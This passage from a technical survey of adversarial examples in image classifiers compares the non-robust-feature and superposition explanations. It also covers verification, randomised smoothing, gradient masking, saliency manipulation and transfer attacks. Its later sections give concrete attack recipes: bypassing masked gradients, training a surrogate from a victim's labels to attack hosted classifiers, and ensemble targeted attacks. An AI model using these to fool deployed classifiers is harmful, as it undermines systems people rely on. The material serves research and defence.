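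They rebuilt CIFAR-10 from a robust network and from an ordinary one, as in the first experiment above, and trained networks on each version with all four methods. They then used a linear classifier to predict the labels from each network's activations, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original pictures. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the pictures with non-robust features gave 65% of the accuracy reached with the original pictures after training with labels, but 14% after diffusion training. For robust features, the figures were 88% and 86%.

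Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method. Their test is stricter than the original claim requires, because a pattern can predict labels well without helping a network fill in a missing patch, and attacks on image classifiers usually target label prediction. The results do count against the broader reading that the hidden patterns describe a picture as fully as the visible ones do.

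They also attacked networks trained on the filtered "robust" pictures with AutoAttack instead of PGD. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, one network kept 18.9% accuracy, close to the original 21.85%. At half the standard ℓ∞ budget, accuracy was 12.4% in one test with labels and 0.2% after contrastive training. Filtering the data therefore gives modest robustness that depends on how the network learns. Engstrom and colleagues had already said they did not consider the dataset the only cause, and these figures suggest that the network and its training contribute a great deal.

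### More concepts than dimensions

The second account starts in representation space, the space of a network's internal activations. Networks seem to represent many concepts as directions in this space. The activations h are then roughly a sum of concept directions vᵢ, each multiplied by the strength aᵢ of that concept in the input. A later layer can read concept j by taking the dot product of h with vⱼ. If every direction has length 1, the result is

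vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The first term is the true strength of concept j. The rest is interference from the other concepts. It disappears if all the directions are perpendicular, but an m-dimensional space has room for only m perpendicular directions. A network in superposition stores more than m concepts by using overlapping directions, while keeping each concept readable enough to use. Stevinson and colleagues give the example of ResNet-18, a common ImageNet network that reads 1,000 class scores from 512 activations.

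Superposition usually does little harm because most inputs contain only a few of the possible concepts. A ReLU with a negative bias can also set small amounts of interference to zero.

Stevinson and colleagues consider a two-dimensional example with three classes, whose directions are v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (0.71, 0.71). The third direction overlaps with each of the others by 0.71. The table shows what a network with these directions computes for four inputs.

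| Strength of concepts 1, 2, 3 | Readings for concepts 1, 2, 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0.71 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0.71 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.71, 0.71, 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0.45, 0 | 1, 0.45, 1.03 | 3 |

The network classifies all three pure inputs correctly. The last input contains a lot of concept 1, some of concept 2 and none of concept 3, yet the network outputs 3 because the first two concepts both add to the third reading. If the three directions were perpendicular, each reading would match the strength of its concept and the network would output 1. If concepts 1 and 2 rarely occur together in natural data, the mistake will be rare until an attacker deliberately adds a little of concept 2.

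### Toy models and ResNet18

Elhage and colleagues, who proposed the superposition hypothesis in 2022, found that a small network became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples once superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis extended that work in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). They trained 30 toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The training data ranged from inputs with every feature present to inputs where each feature appeared only 10% of the time. Sparser data lead a network to store more features per dimension, so Gorton and Lewis could vary superposition by varying sparsity.

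Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but dipped where pairs of features pointed in opposite directions along one dimension. Changing the sparsity also changes the test data, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have made the networks with the most superposition look more robust, because fewer of their ReLUs are switched on.

They then tested the reverse direction by training new toy networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. This adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and the number of features stored per dimension. In one pair of networks, the ordinary network had about twice as much average interference between features as the robust one. The robust networks often resisted attacks better than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the feature directions probably matters as well as their number.

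Gorton and Lewis could test whether versions of ResNet18 trained to be more robust had less superposition. They could not test the reverse, whether reducing superposition would make the network robust, because nobody knew how to reduce superposition in a real network.

They could not measure superposition in ResNet18 directly either, so they used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a network's activations from a few directions at a time, chosen from a large learned set. With the same number of directions allowed, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since overlapping features should be harder to separate. They also found that PGD attacks activated an average of 351 autoencoder features in the last stage of the network, compared with 126 for clean pictures and 128 for a one-step attack.

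Lower reconstruction error may have other causes, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that nobody has tested for them. On the rival account, a robust network that ignores non-robust features has less to represent, which could make its activations easier to rebuild. The survey also reports mixed results from a second measurement. Bereska and colleagues (2025) estimated how many features a network uses from how evenly activity is spread over its autoencoder features. Adversarial training reduced this number for hard tasks or small networks, but increased it for easy tasks and networks with spare capacity. The two measurements use different definitions of a feature, and both depend on how well the autoencoder recovers the network's own features.

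### Predicting an attack from class directions

Stevinson and colleagues avoided this problem by studying the last layer of a classifier, where the directions are known. The score of class c is w_c · h, so the weights w_c give the direction for that class.

In their first, artificial task, each input contains several numbers for each of k classes, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input to m dimensions, h = W_e x, and then computes the k class scores. With m smaller than k, the class directions must overlap, yet the networks were over 95% accurate. The researchers could recompute the correct class after any change to the input, so they counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct class didn't.

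The best attack follows from a short calculation. To move the answer from class s to class t, the attacker has to raise the difference between their scores, (w_t − w_s) · h. A change δ to the input changes h by W_e δ, so it raises the difference by

(w_t − w_s) · W_e δ = δ · W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

For a fixed Euclidean length ε, this is largest when δ points the same way as the vector it is multiplied by:

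δ = ε · W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s) / ‖W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)‖

Each input number therefore changes in proportion to the overlap between its direction and w_t − w_s. In the three-concept example, the best attack from class 1 to class 3 changes the concepts in the proportions −0.29, 0.71 and 0.29, so it raises concept 2 more than twice as much as concept 3, the target class. Starting from a pure example of class 1, a change of length 0.36 is enough. If the three directions were perpendicular, the attacker would need a change of length 0.71, at which point the correct class would be changing too.

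An attack's effect depends on how the directions are arranged as well as on the number of dimensions. With the directions above, an attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change concept 3. If v₃ is (0.71, −0.71) instead, the same attack lowers concept 3 by more than it changes concept 1 or concept 2.

The group compared this formula with the attacks that PGD found. Cosine similarity is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

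| Classes k | Dimensions m | PGD and the formula | Random direction and the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

Adding a ReLU to the outputs left the similarity at 0.96 and 0.92 for the two larger networks. In the largest linear network, an attack that estimated gradients from queries had a similarity of 0.79, and Square Attack had 0.55.

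The close match with PGD is unsurprising, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows gradients. The formula would also hold in a network with perpendicular directions, so, as Shi and colleagues point out, it doesn't show on its own that superposition causes the vulnerability. Experiments that vary the amount of compression provide better evidence.

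### What happens without compression

When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples at any of the budgets tested. Robust accuracy fell steadily as the group added classes without adding dimensions:

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
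| Robust accuracy, 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With one class per dimension, the figures are below 100% probably because ordinary mistakes and changes that alter the correct class also lower robust accuracy. In another test, the group forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's inputs unchanged.

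These controls are strong evidence for the mechanism in this task, but they removed the overlap by giving the network more dimensions or fewer classes. Shi and colleagues stress that this differs from removing the overlap in a network of fixed width that must still represent the same number of features.

The group also used the task to test transfer. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, all the overlaps are the same, and so is the best attack. Training tends to separate concepts that often occur together, because interference between them would be costly. Correlations in the data therefore limit which arrangements a network can learn. The group trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data and compared 45 pairs for each:

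| Data | Similarity of geometry (6 classes, 2 dimensions) | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs | 0.18 | 5% |
| Inputs correlated in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| All classes correlated in a ring | 0.92 | 98% |

When the classes form a ring, each tends to occur with its neighbours, so every network has to arrange them in the same order. If the inputs are independent instead, many arrangements work equally well, and an attack built for one arrangement usually fails on another.

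### Vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues then studied vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and combine information across them. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores and varied its width. Many nonlinear layers separate the pixels from this layer, so the formula no longer gives the exact attack.

Instead, they checked whether overlaps between class directions predict how an attack affects the classes it isn't aimed at. For each successful attack, they estimated how much the pixel change raised or lowered every class score. They compared this with the overlap w_c · (w_t − w_s) for each class c, leaving out the original and target classes. These are the correlations for attacks of up to 2 colour levels:

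| Dimensions per class | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

One attack that made a network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship. The trend was the same for attacks of 4 and 8 colour levels, and it also appeared in ResNet-50. That network's CIFAR-10 accuracy stayed above 94% at every width, so the trend isn't merely a side effect of lower accuracy.

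A narrow layer isn't always needed. As weight decay, a penalty on large weights, increased in networks with 384 available dimensions, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Vision transformers trained from different random starting points developed similar overlaps, apparently because the same classes were hard for them to tell apart. When training instead started from a network already trained on millions of other images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, and the classes were about equally spaced, in an order that differed from run to run.

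The correlations show only which class scores change together under attack. A separate CIFAR-10 test directly measured how easy the network is to fool, again with changes of up to 2 colour levels. The corrupted pictures had ordinary flaws such as blur, noise or fog.

| Dimensions per class | Unaltered pictures | Corrupted pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
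| 0.3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 1.0 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that adversarial vulnerability isn't just a symptom of low capacity, because accuracy under attack didn't follow accuracy on corrupted pictures. But the figures also weaken their own explanation. The widest layer had room for ten perpendicular class directions, and the average overlap between classes was only 0.12, yet an attack with a quarter of the standard budget cut accuracy from 89% to 14%. Overlap between class directions in the last layer therefore can't be the main reason these networks are fragile. Superposition in earlier layers might be, but nobody knows the concept directions there.

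### Do the two accounts compete?

A non-robust feature is a pattern in the data, while superposition is a way of storing patterns. A single attack could involve both by changing faint but useful patterns whose directions overlap with that of the target class. Under both accounts, making a network more robust should make it less accurate. In the first, the network stops using patterns that help it classify, like the second measurement in the cats-and-dogs example. In the second, it loses some of its storage capacity.

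According to Ilyas and colleagues, whether a feature is fragile depends on the data and on which changes the attacker may make. Stevinson and colleagues disagree, arguing that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the network's output.

Only superposition explains the results of the artificial task. The data contain no misleading patterns, since the numbers in each input are genuine evidence for their classes, and a classifier that simply added them up would have no adversarial examples. The errors appear when the network has to compress the input.

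The results from the filtered CIFAR-10 images fit the first account better than superposition. The network became more robust when only its training images changed, and it kept the same number of dimensions. Superposition could explain this only if the filtered images contain fewer features to store, and nobody has measured whether they do.

Both accounts can explain why networks learn from attacked pictures with wrong labels. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the attacks contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves. The three-concept example shows how this might work. An attack that pushes an input from class 1 to class 3 mostly raises concept 2, and an attack from class 2 to class 3 mostly raises concept 1. But the average of these attacks raises concept 3 the most. The same pattern holds for attacks toward the other two classes, so a new network could learn the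 right associations from many such attacks with random labels. Gorton and Lewis did not test their explanation on photographs.

Neither account easily explains Nakkiran's example of black and white squares, which has only two classes and no fragile pattern in the data. The network becomes vulnerable by memorising wrong labels.

Stevinson and colleagues say their experiments show that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Introducing it made a robust network vulnerable, at least in the artificial task. The cats-and-dogs classifier has no superposition, because its two features fit in two dimensions without overlapping, yet a small change fools it. Nakkiran's attacks show that non-robust features aren't necessary either. An attacker needs only one weakness, and a search for the smallest change will find whichever is easiest to exploit. Removing one cause may therefore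 leave a network almost as easy to fool as before.

Shi and colleagues conclude that overlapping directions are linked to vulnerability in controlled examples, but that it is still unknown how common or important this mechanism is in deep networks generally. The missing experiment is to reduce the overlap in a trained network, without changing its width or its accuracy on ordinary pictures, and measure whether the network becomes harder to fool.

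## Does it matter that networks are opaque?

A model is opaque if there is no readable account of how its parameters produce its output. Nobody knows which concepts most of the directions inside a deep network represent, so an engineer who has every parameter still can't explain why the network mistook a cat for a truck. A model is secret if its owner keeps the parameters from other people. Many deep networks are opaque even though anyone can download their parameters. A spam filter that uses a short list of word weights is not opaque, even if its owner keeps the list secret on a private server.

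Either property could cause errors, hide them from the people who want to fix them, or hinder attackers.

### Fooling a model that anyone can read

A model can be easy to interpret and still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. The five-input classifier from the earlier fast gradient sign method example has only five weights and a threshold, and anyone who reads them can predict the attack. The linear detectors for malicious PDF files and Android apps had many more weights but were no harder to interpret, and attackers got nearly every malicious file past them.

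Opacity doesn't hinder a white-box attacker, because backpropagation works whether or not anyone knows what the neurons do. Understanding the network may not improve the attack. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, the researchers knew every class direction, and the attack they derived from that knowledge was almost the same as the one PGD found without it.

Keeping a network secret hinders attackers, who must then estimate gradients from queries or build the attack on another model. But secrecy doesn't remove the network's errors, and it makes them harder for outside researchers to find.

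### What opacity costs the defender

For a linear classifier, an engineer can calculate the largest change an attacker can cause in the score with one sum, and so can tell exactly which pictures are safe. Nobody can tell this by reading a deep network's parameters, and a failed attack doesn't prove that a picture is safe. Proving that requires a program called a verifier, which analyzes all the permitted changes to a picture at once.

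*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem of verifying a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. Once a verifier has fixed which ReLUs pass their input on and which output zero, the network is linear and standard methods can check it quickly, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. A program can quickly confirm that a proposed counterexample works. However, every known method of finding one, or of ruling one out, takes exponential time in the worst case.

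Katz et al. tested their verifier, Reluplex, on 45 prototype networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs, each of which can be active or inactive, giving about 10⁹⁰ combinations, but the verifier could ignore many of the ReLUs. It proved, for example, that a network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. In these original tests, some checks took days and others never finished.

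Opacity doesn't cause this worst-case difficulty. The proof of NP-completeness translates logical formulas into networks. Anyone who knows the formula knows what each neuron in the resulting network is for, yet checking the network is as hard as solving the formula. Understanding a network's structure can still make particular cases easier. For instance, specialised programs can quickly check networks with a known lattice structure.

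### The networks that verifiers can handle

Most modern verifiers calculate bounds on each layer's output instead of trying every combination. The simplest method passes a range of possible values through the network, but it loses track of how the values are related. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next adds the results to get 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. The simplest method treats the two intermediate values as independent and gives a range from −4 to 4.

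Better methods keep each bound as a formula in the original inputs. If the bounds are still too loose to settle the question, a complete verifier splits the problem into two cases, one with a particular ReLU on and the other with it off. It keeps splitting until it has an answer or runs out of time. An incomplete verifier stops without splitting and may return "unknown".

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest image classifier in that year's competition for neural network verifiers had 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. The same network was the largest image classifier a year earlier, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The winning verifier in 2026, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties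 set for this network, with an average time limit of 20 minutes per property, but some of the properties allowed the attacker to change only one pixel.

Size is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The same verifier proved only 123 of 200 properties on two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, even though the perturbation budget was only 1/255. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed this test and left out pictures that were easy to verify or that a strong attack could fool. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 properties. But the test has almost no fragile pictures, so it can't reveal false proofs, and the organisers counted ten of ACT's answers on other tasks as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

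Engineers can also train networks to be easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues give results for several CIFAR-10 networks of this kind, with up to 1,000 seconds for each picture:

| ℓ∞ budget | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
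| 8/255 | Wider | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At 8/255, the best official RobustBench entry has an ordinary accuracy of 93.68% and a measured robust accuracy of 73.71%. Proofs of robustness are therefore available mainly for much less accurate networks. At 2/255, the wider network has been proven robust on fewer inputs than the narrower one, but it could actually be more robust. Its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%, while the narrower network's is at most 72.62%.

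Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a network's weights across two processors without changing the bounds, but the verifier also stores adjustable values for individual neurons, and these took up most of the memory during a complete search. Even a successful proof covers only changes to one picture.

### A guarantee from the answers alone

Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network altogether. It turns any classifier f into a new classifier g, which adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, asks f for an answer, repeats this many times and outputs the most common class. Suppose f gives the same class for a share p of all noisy copies, where p is more than half. Then g gives that class for every input within a Euclidean distance of

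R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance to a flat decision boundary. Here it is a guarantee for boundaries of any shape, because no boundary lets the majority disappear after a shorter move than a flat one does. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved that nobody can improve this guarantee using p alone.

In practice, p has to be estimated from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.25, this gives a radius of 0.62, which is more than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Using 100,000 copies, all with the same answer, would raise the radius only to 0.95. A larger σ also increases the radius, but then f has to recognise noisier pictures.

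The guarantee is much weaker for ℓ∞ attacks. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) explains that changing all d input values by ε produces a change of length ε√d, so a radius of R covers an ℓ∞ budget of only R/√d. A radius of 0.62 protects against changes of 2.8 colour levels in a CIFAR-10 picture, but only 0.4 levels in a standard ImageNet picture, which is less than an image file can record. Covering the standard 8 levels with the same p would require noise with σ = 0.71 on CIFAR-10 and 4.9 on ImageNet, on a scale where colour values run only from 0 to 1.

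Other kinds of noise don't solve the problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that any noise that gives an ℓ∞ guarantee for every classifier must grow in proportion to ε√d on nearly all pixels. They conclude that the noise will eventually drown out the useful information in large pictures. Whether it does depends on how much the pixels repeat one another. If each pixel of a small picture becomes a block of four copies, a classifier that averages each block halves the noise, so it can tolerate twice the σ. The radius and √d both double, so the ℓ∞ guarantee stays the same.

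Part of the weakness comes from ignoring everything about the network except p. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves that no method that uses only p can guarantee a radius much larger than a constant times 1/√d against ℓ∞ attacks, and suggests collecting more information about the classifier. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing* describes a later method that also measures the network's answers under a second kind of noise. Under some conditions, the ℓ2 radius this method guarantees can grow with √d, which would cancel the 1/√d factor.

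### Hidden gradients

A defence can also hide the gradient that an attacker follows. Suppose it rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification. A tiny change to a value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The defence is neither opaque nor secret, since anyone can read the rounding rule. Hiding the gradient in this way is called gradient masking, and Carlini and Wagner had already exposed the same weakness in defensive distillation.

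Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted, all supposedly robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on hidden gradients, which came in three forms, and each form had a remedy:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, as with rounding. The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but on the backward pass treats the rounding step as if it left the picture unchanged.
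- Stochastic gradients vary because the defence makes random changes to the picture or the network. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when the defence runs a long series of computations on the input. The attacker searches over a different set of variables that avoids this series.

Under attack, six of the seven defences had accuracies between 0% and 9% when used without adversarial training. The seventh kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which did not rely on hidden gradients, had an accuracy of 47% under attack.

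Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks work better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't always succeed.
- Random sampling finds errors where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

They warned that the list might miss some cases, but other researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that add random noise inside the network and concluded that passing the test doesn't rule out masking. Masking can also be accidental. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traced zero gradients in networks trained on voting data to the limited precision of computer arithmetic. According to *Laundering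 AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), recent evaluations still find that many defences fail once attackers adapt to them, although adversarial training holds up comparatively well.

### Do robust networks become more readable?

The input gradient of an ordinary network looks like noise to a person when it is drawn as a picture. The gradients of adversarially trained networks tend to follow the visible parts of the object. The difference is clearest when someone changes a photograph step by step to raise its score for another class. The result is generally a grainy version of the same photograph with an ordinary network, but a picture that resembles the new class with an adversarially trained one. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that randomised smoothing has the same effect, so the effect doesn't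 depend on training with attacked pictures.

Two explanations draw on accounts from earlier sections. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* reports that adversarial training moves gradients closer to the manifold of natural images. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) attributes the change to robust features, which are more likely to be patterns people can see.

The link also holds in the other direction. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained networks directly to have gradients that make visual sense, and the networks became considerably more robust. This is the best evidence that readability and robustness are connected, but it doesn't show that understanding a network makes it robust, because the training changed the gradients that attackers follow. Readable gradients aren't enough for strong robustness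 either. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) found readable gradients in networks that had been trained against very weak attacks and had little robustness to stronger ones.

Even a readable gradient shows only which pixels would affect the answer to one picture, not how the network computes that answer. This information can also be unstable. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) compared saliency maps, which mark the pixels that seem to matter most to an answer. The maps differed noticeably between networks trained identically except for the random seed. They also changed with the strength of the attacks used in training, and the strength that gave clear maps for three pictures gave a noisy one for a fourth.

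### Explanations that an attacker can change

An attacker can change a network's saliency map without changing its answer. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues in which a barely visible change to a picture left the network's label the same but moved the highlighted area to parts that a person would consider irrelevant. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) reports producing almost any chosen map while keeping the network's output constant.

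The second paper blames the curvature of the network's function. An invented example with two inputs shows how this works:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 · sin(1000x₂)

The second input, x₂, changes the output by at most 0.01 in either direction, but the output's slope with respect to x₂ is 10 · cos(1000x₂), which varies between −10 and 10. Where this slope is zero, a map based on the gradient shows that only x₁ matters. Moving x₂ from there by less than 0.002 can make it look ten times as important as x₁, although the output hardly changes.

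Smoothing the explanation makes such manipulation harder without changing the network. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) instead trained networks to give similar maps for original and attacked pictures, which made the maps more stable, and clearer on unaltered pictures. But an engineer who uses an ordinary saliency map to investigate an attack can't assume the map is reliable, because the attacker may have altered it with the same change that fooled the classifier.

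### A cause, or an obstacle to repair?

The evidence suggests that opacity makes adversarial vulnerability harder to address but doesn't cause it. Readable models also fail under attack, and no attack described so far needs the network to be hard to understand. Opacity and vulnerability could still share a cause. For example, superposition makes a network's activations harder to interpret and can also let an attacker use one concept to raise the score of another. Removing superposition might make a network both more readable and more robust, without either change causing the other.

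If engineers can't understand how a network computes its output, they can't find the faulty computation and correct only that part. They have to retrain the whole network or add noise to its inputs, and both usually reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. But being able to read a model doesn't guarantee that they can fix it. The attack on the hardened Android malware detector succeeded every time, even though the detector was readable.

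## How often does an attack on one model fool another?

A surrogate, the model an attacker builds the attack on, may differ from the victim in several ways:

- Random seed: the models share a design and training data but start from different random weights.
- Training set: they learned from different examples of the same classes.
- Architecture: they arrange their layers and connections differently.
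- Learning method: one might be a neural network and the other a decision tree.
- Task: *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) includes attacks that carry over from a model that labels every pixel to one that locates objects.

### Calculating a transfer rate

For a surrogate s and a victim t, one common definition is

transfer rate from s to t = (pictures that t gets right before the attack and wrong after it) / (pictures that t gets right before the attack)

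The attacker uses only model s to alter the pictures. The rate at which these pictures fool model t can be very different from the rate at which pictures altered using t fool s.

Other researchers divide all of the victim's wrong answers by the number of attacked pictures. Guo and colleagues give this formula, as do Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. Suppose the victim normally gets 800 of 1,000 pictures right. After an attacker alters all 1,000, it gets 360 wrong, including the 200 it would have got wrong anyway. The first formula gives 160/800, or 20%, and the second gives 360/1,000, or 36%. An attack that did nothing would score 0% by the first formula and 20% by the second.

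A third option is to use only pictures that every model in the study classifies correctly, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) does. This makes the models easier to compare, but it leaves out difficult pictures, which are probably the easiest to attack. Transfer studies also often allow changes of 16/255, twice the standard CIFAR-10 budget, and the same paper warns that this can make transfer look more common than it is.

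### Early results on handwritten digits

Szegedy and colleagues published the first tables of transfer rates in 2013. Attacks on a network with two layers of 100 neurons also fooled a network with two layers of 200 on 6.6% of digits, while attacks on the larger network fooled the smaller one on 20.3%. A heavily regularised linear classifier got 21.1% of the digits altered to fool the smaller network wrong, but it also got 21.2% of the unaltered digits wrong, so the attack did not raise its error rate.

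They then split the training digits into two halves. The table shows how often attacks on a network trained on the first half fooled two other networks, along with the error rates under random noise of the same size.

| Average change per pixel | Different design, same half | Same design, other half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06, tailored | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| 0.06, noise | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.10, tailored | 98% | 43% |
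| 0.10, noise | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smaller tailored change was just large enough to fool the surrogate, so it moved the input barely past the surrogate's decision boundary. A victim model whose boundary was slightly farther away would still classify the input correctly. Enlarging the change in the same direction made transfer far more common.

In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow compared five learning methods on the same kind of digits: deep networks, support vector machines, logistic regression, decision trees and nearest neighbours. Logistic regression is a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. Decision trees apply a series of yes-or-no tests to individual pixels, and nearest neighbours gives each new picture the label of the most similar training picture.

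They first trained five models with each method, each on a separate set of 10,000 digits. Attacks transferred between logistic regression models more than 94% of the time and between deep networks at least 49% of the time. Transfer was generally weaker within the other three methods.

Attacks also transferred between different machine learning methods. Those built on logistic regression fooled a support vector machine on 91.43% of digits and a decision tree on 87.42%. The deep network was the hardest to fool, with rates from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on the model the attack was built on. A vote among all five models was still wrong on up to 44.14% of altered digits. However, most of these attacks used large changes. The gradient-based ones changed each pixel by up to 0.25, about eight times the standard limit for CIFAR-10.

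### Training a surrogate on the victim's answers

A surrogate trained separately from the victim relies partly on luck, as *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) points out. An attacker who can query the victim can improve the odds by training the surrogate to imitate it. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, developed a method that needs only the victim's labels:

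1. Collect a few typical inputs, such as ten pictures of each digit, and ask the victim to label them.
2. Train a surrogate F on those labels.
3. From each input x, make a new one, x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_y(x)), where y is the victim's label for x, F_y is the surrogate's output for that label, and λ is a small step size.
4. Ask the victim to label the new inputs, add them to the training set, and repeat from step 2.

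Step 3 picks inputs where the surrogate's output is changing quickly, so the victim's answers help locate the decision boundary. Querying the victim with random noise instead didn't produce a useful surrogate. The training set doubles each round, so an attacker who starts with 100 inputs has made 800 queries after three rounds and 6,400 after six.

The group used this method against a deep network hosted by MetaMind, an online service, which misclassified 84.24% of the altered inputs. The second 2016 paper attacked digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google:

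| Surrogate | Queries | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| Deep network | 800 | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| Deep network | 6,400 | 96.78% | 97.17% |

The researchers had themselves uploaded the training digits, and each service had automatically trained a classifier on them. Both classifiers were only about 92% accurate on unaltered digits, Amazon's was itself a logistic regression, and the attack could change each pixel by 0.3. So although the experiments show that labels alone are enough to build a working surrogate, they provide little evidence about how well a stronger commercial product would have resisted.

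The copy doesn't have to be very accurate. In tests on the researchers' own classifiers, deep-network surrogates agreed with most victims on only about 77% to 83% of digits. Once the surrogate is ready, the attacker can use it on any number of pictures without further queries, whereas estimating gradients takes new queries for each picture. Large models are harder to copy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) estimates that only a handful of companies could have trained an imitation of GPT-3, a large language model from 2020.

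### Why targeted attacks seldom transfer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, moved from digits to ImageNet, testing five networks on 100 pictures that all five classified correctly. Untargeted attacks built on one network fooled another on 61% to 95% of the pictures. Targeted attacks always produced the chosen label on the network they were built on, but another network gave that label for only 0% to 4% of the pictures. With 1,000 classes to choose from, two networks can easily both misclassify a picture without giving it the same wrong label.

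To make the chosen label transfer, Liu and colleagues attacked several networks at once:

minimise over x′: −log( (1/k) · Σᵢ pᵢ(target class | x′) )

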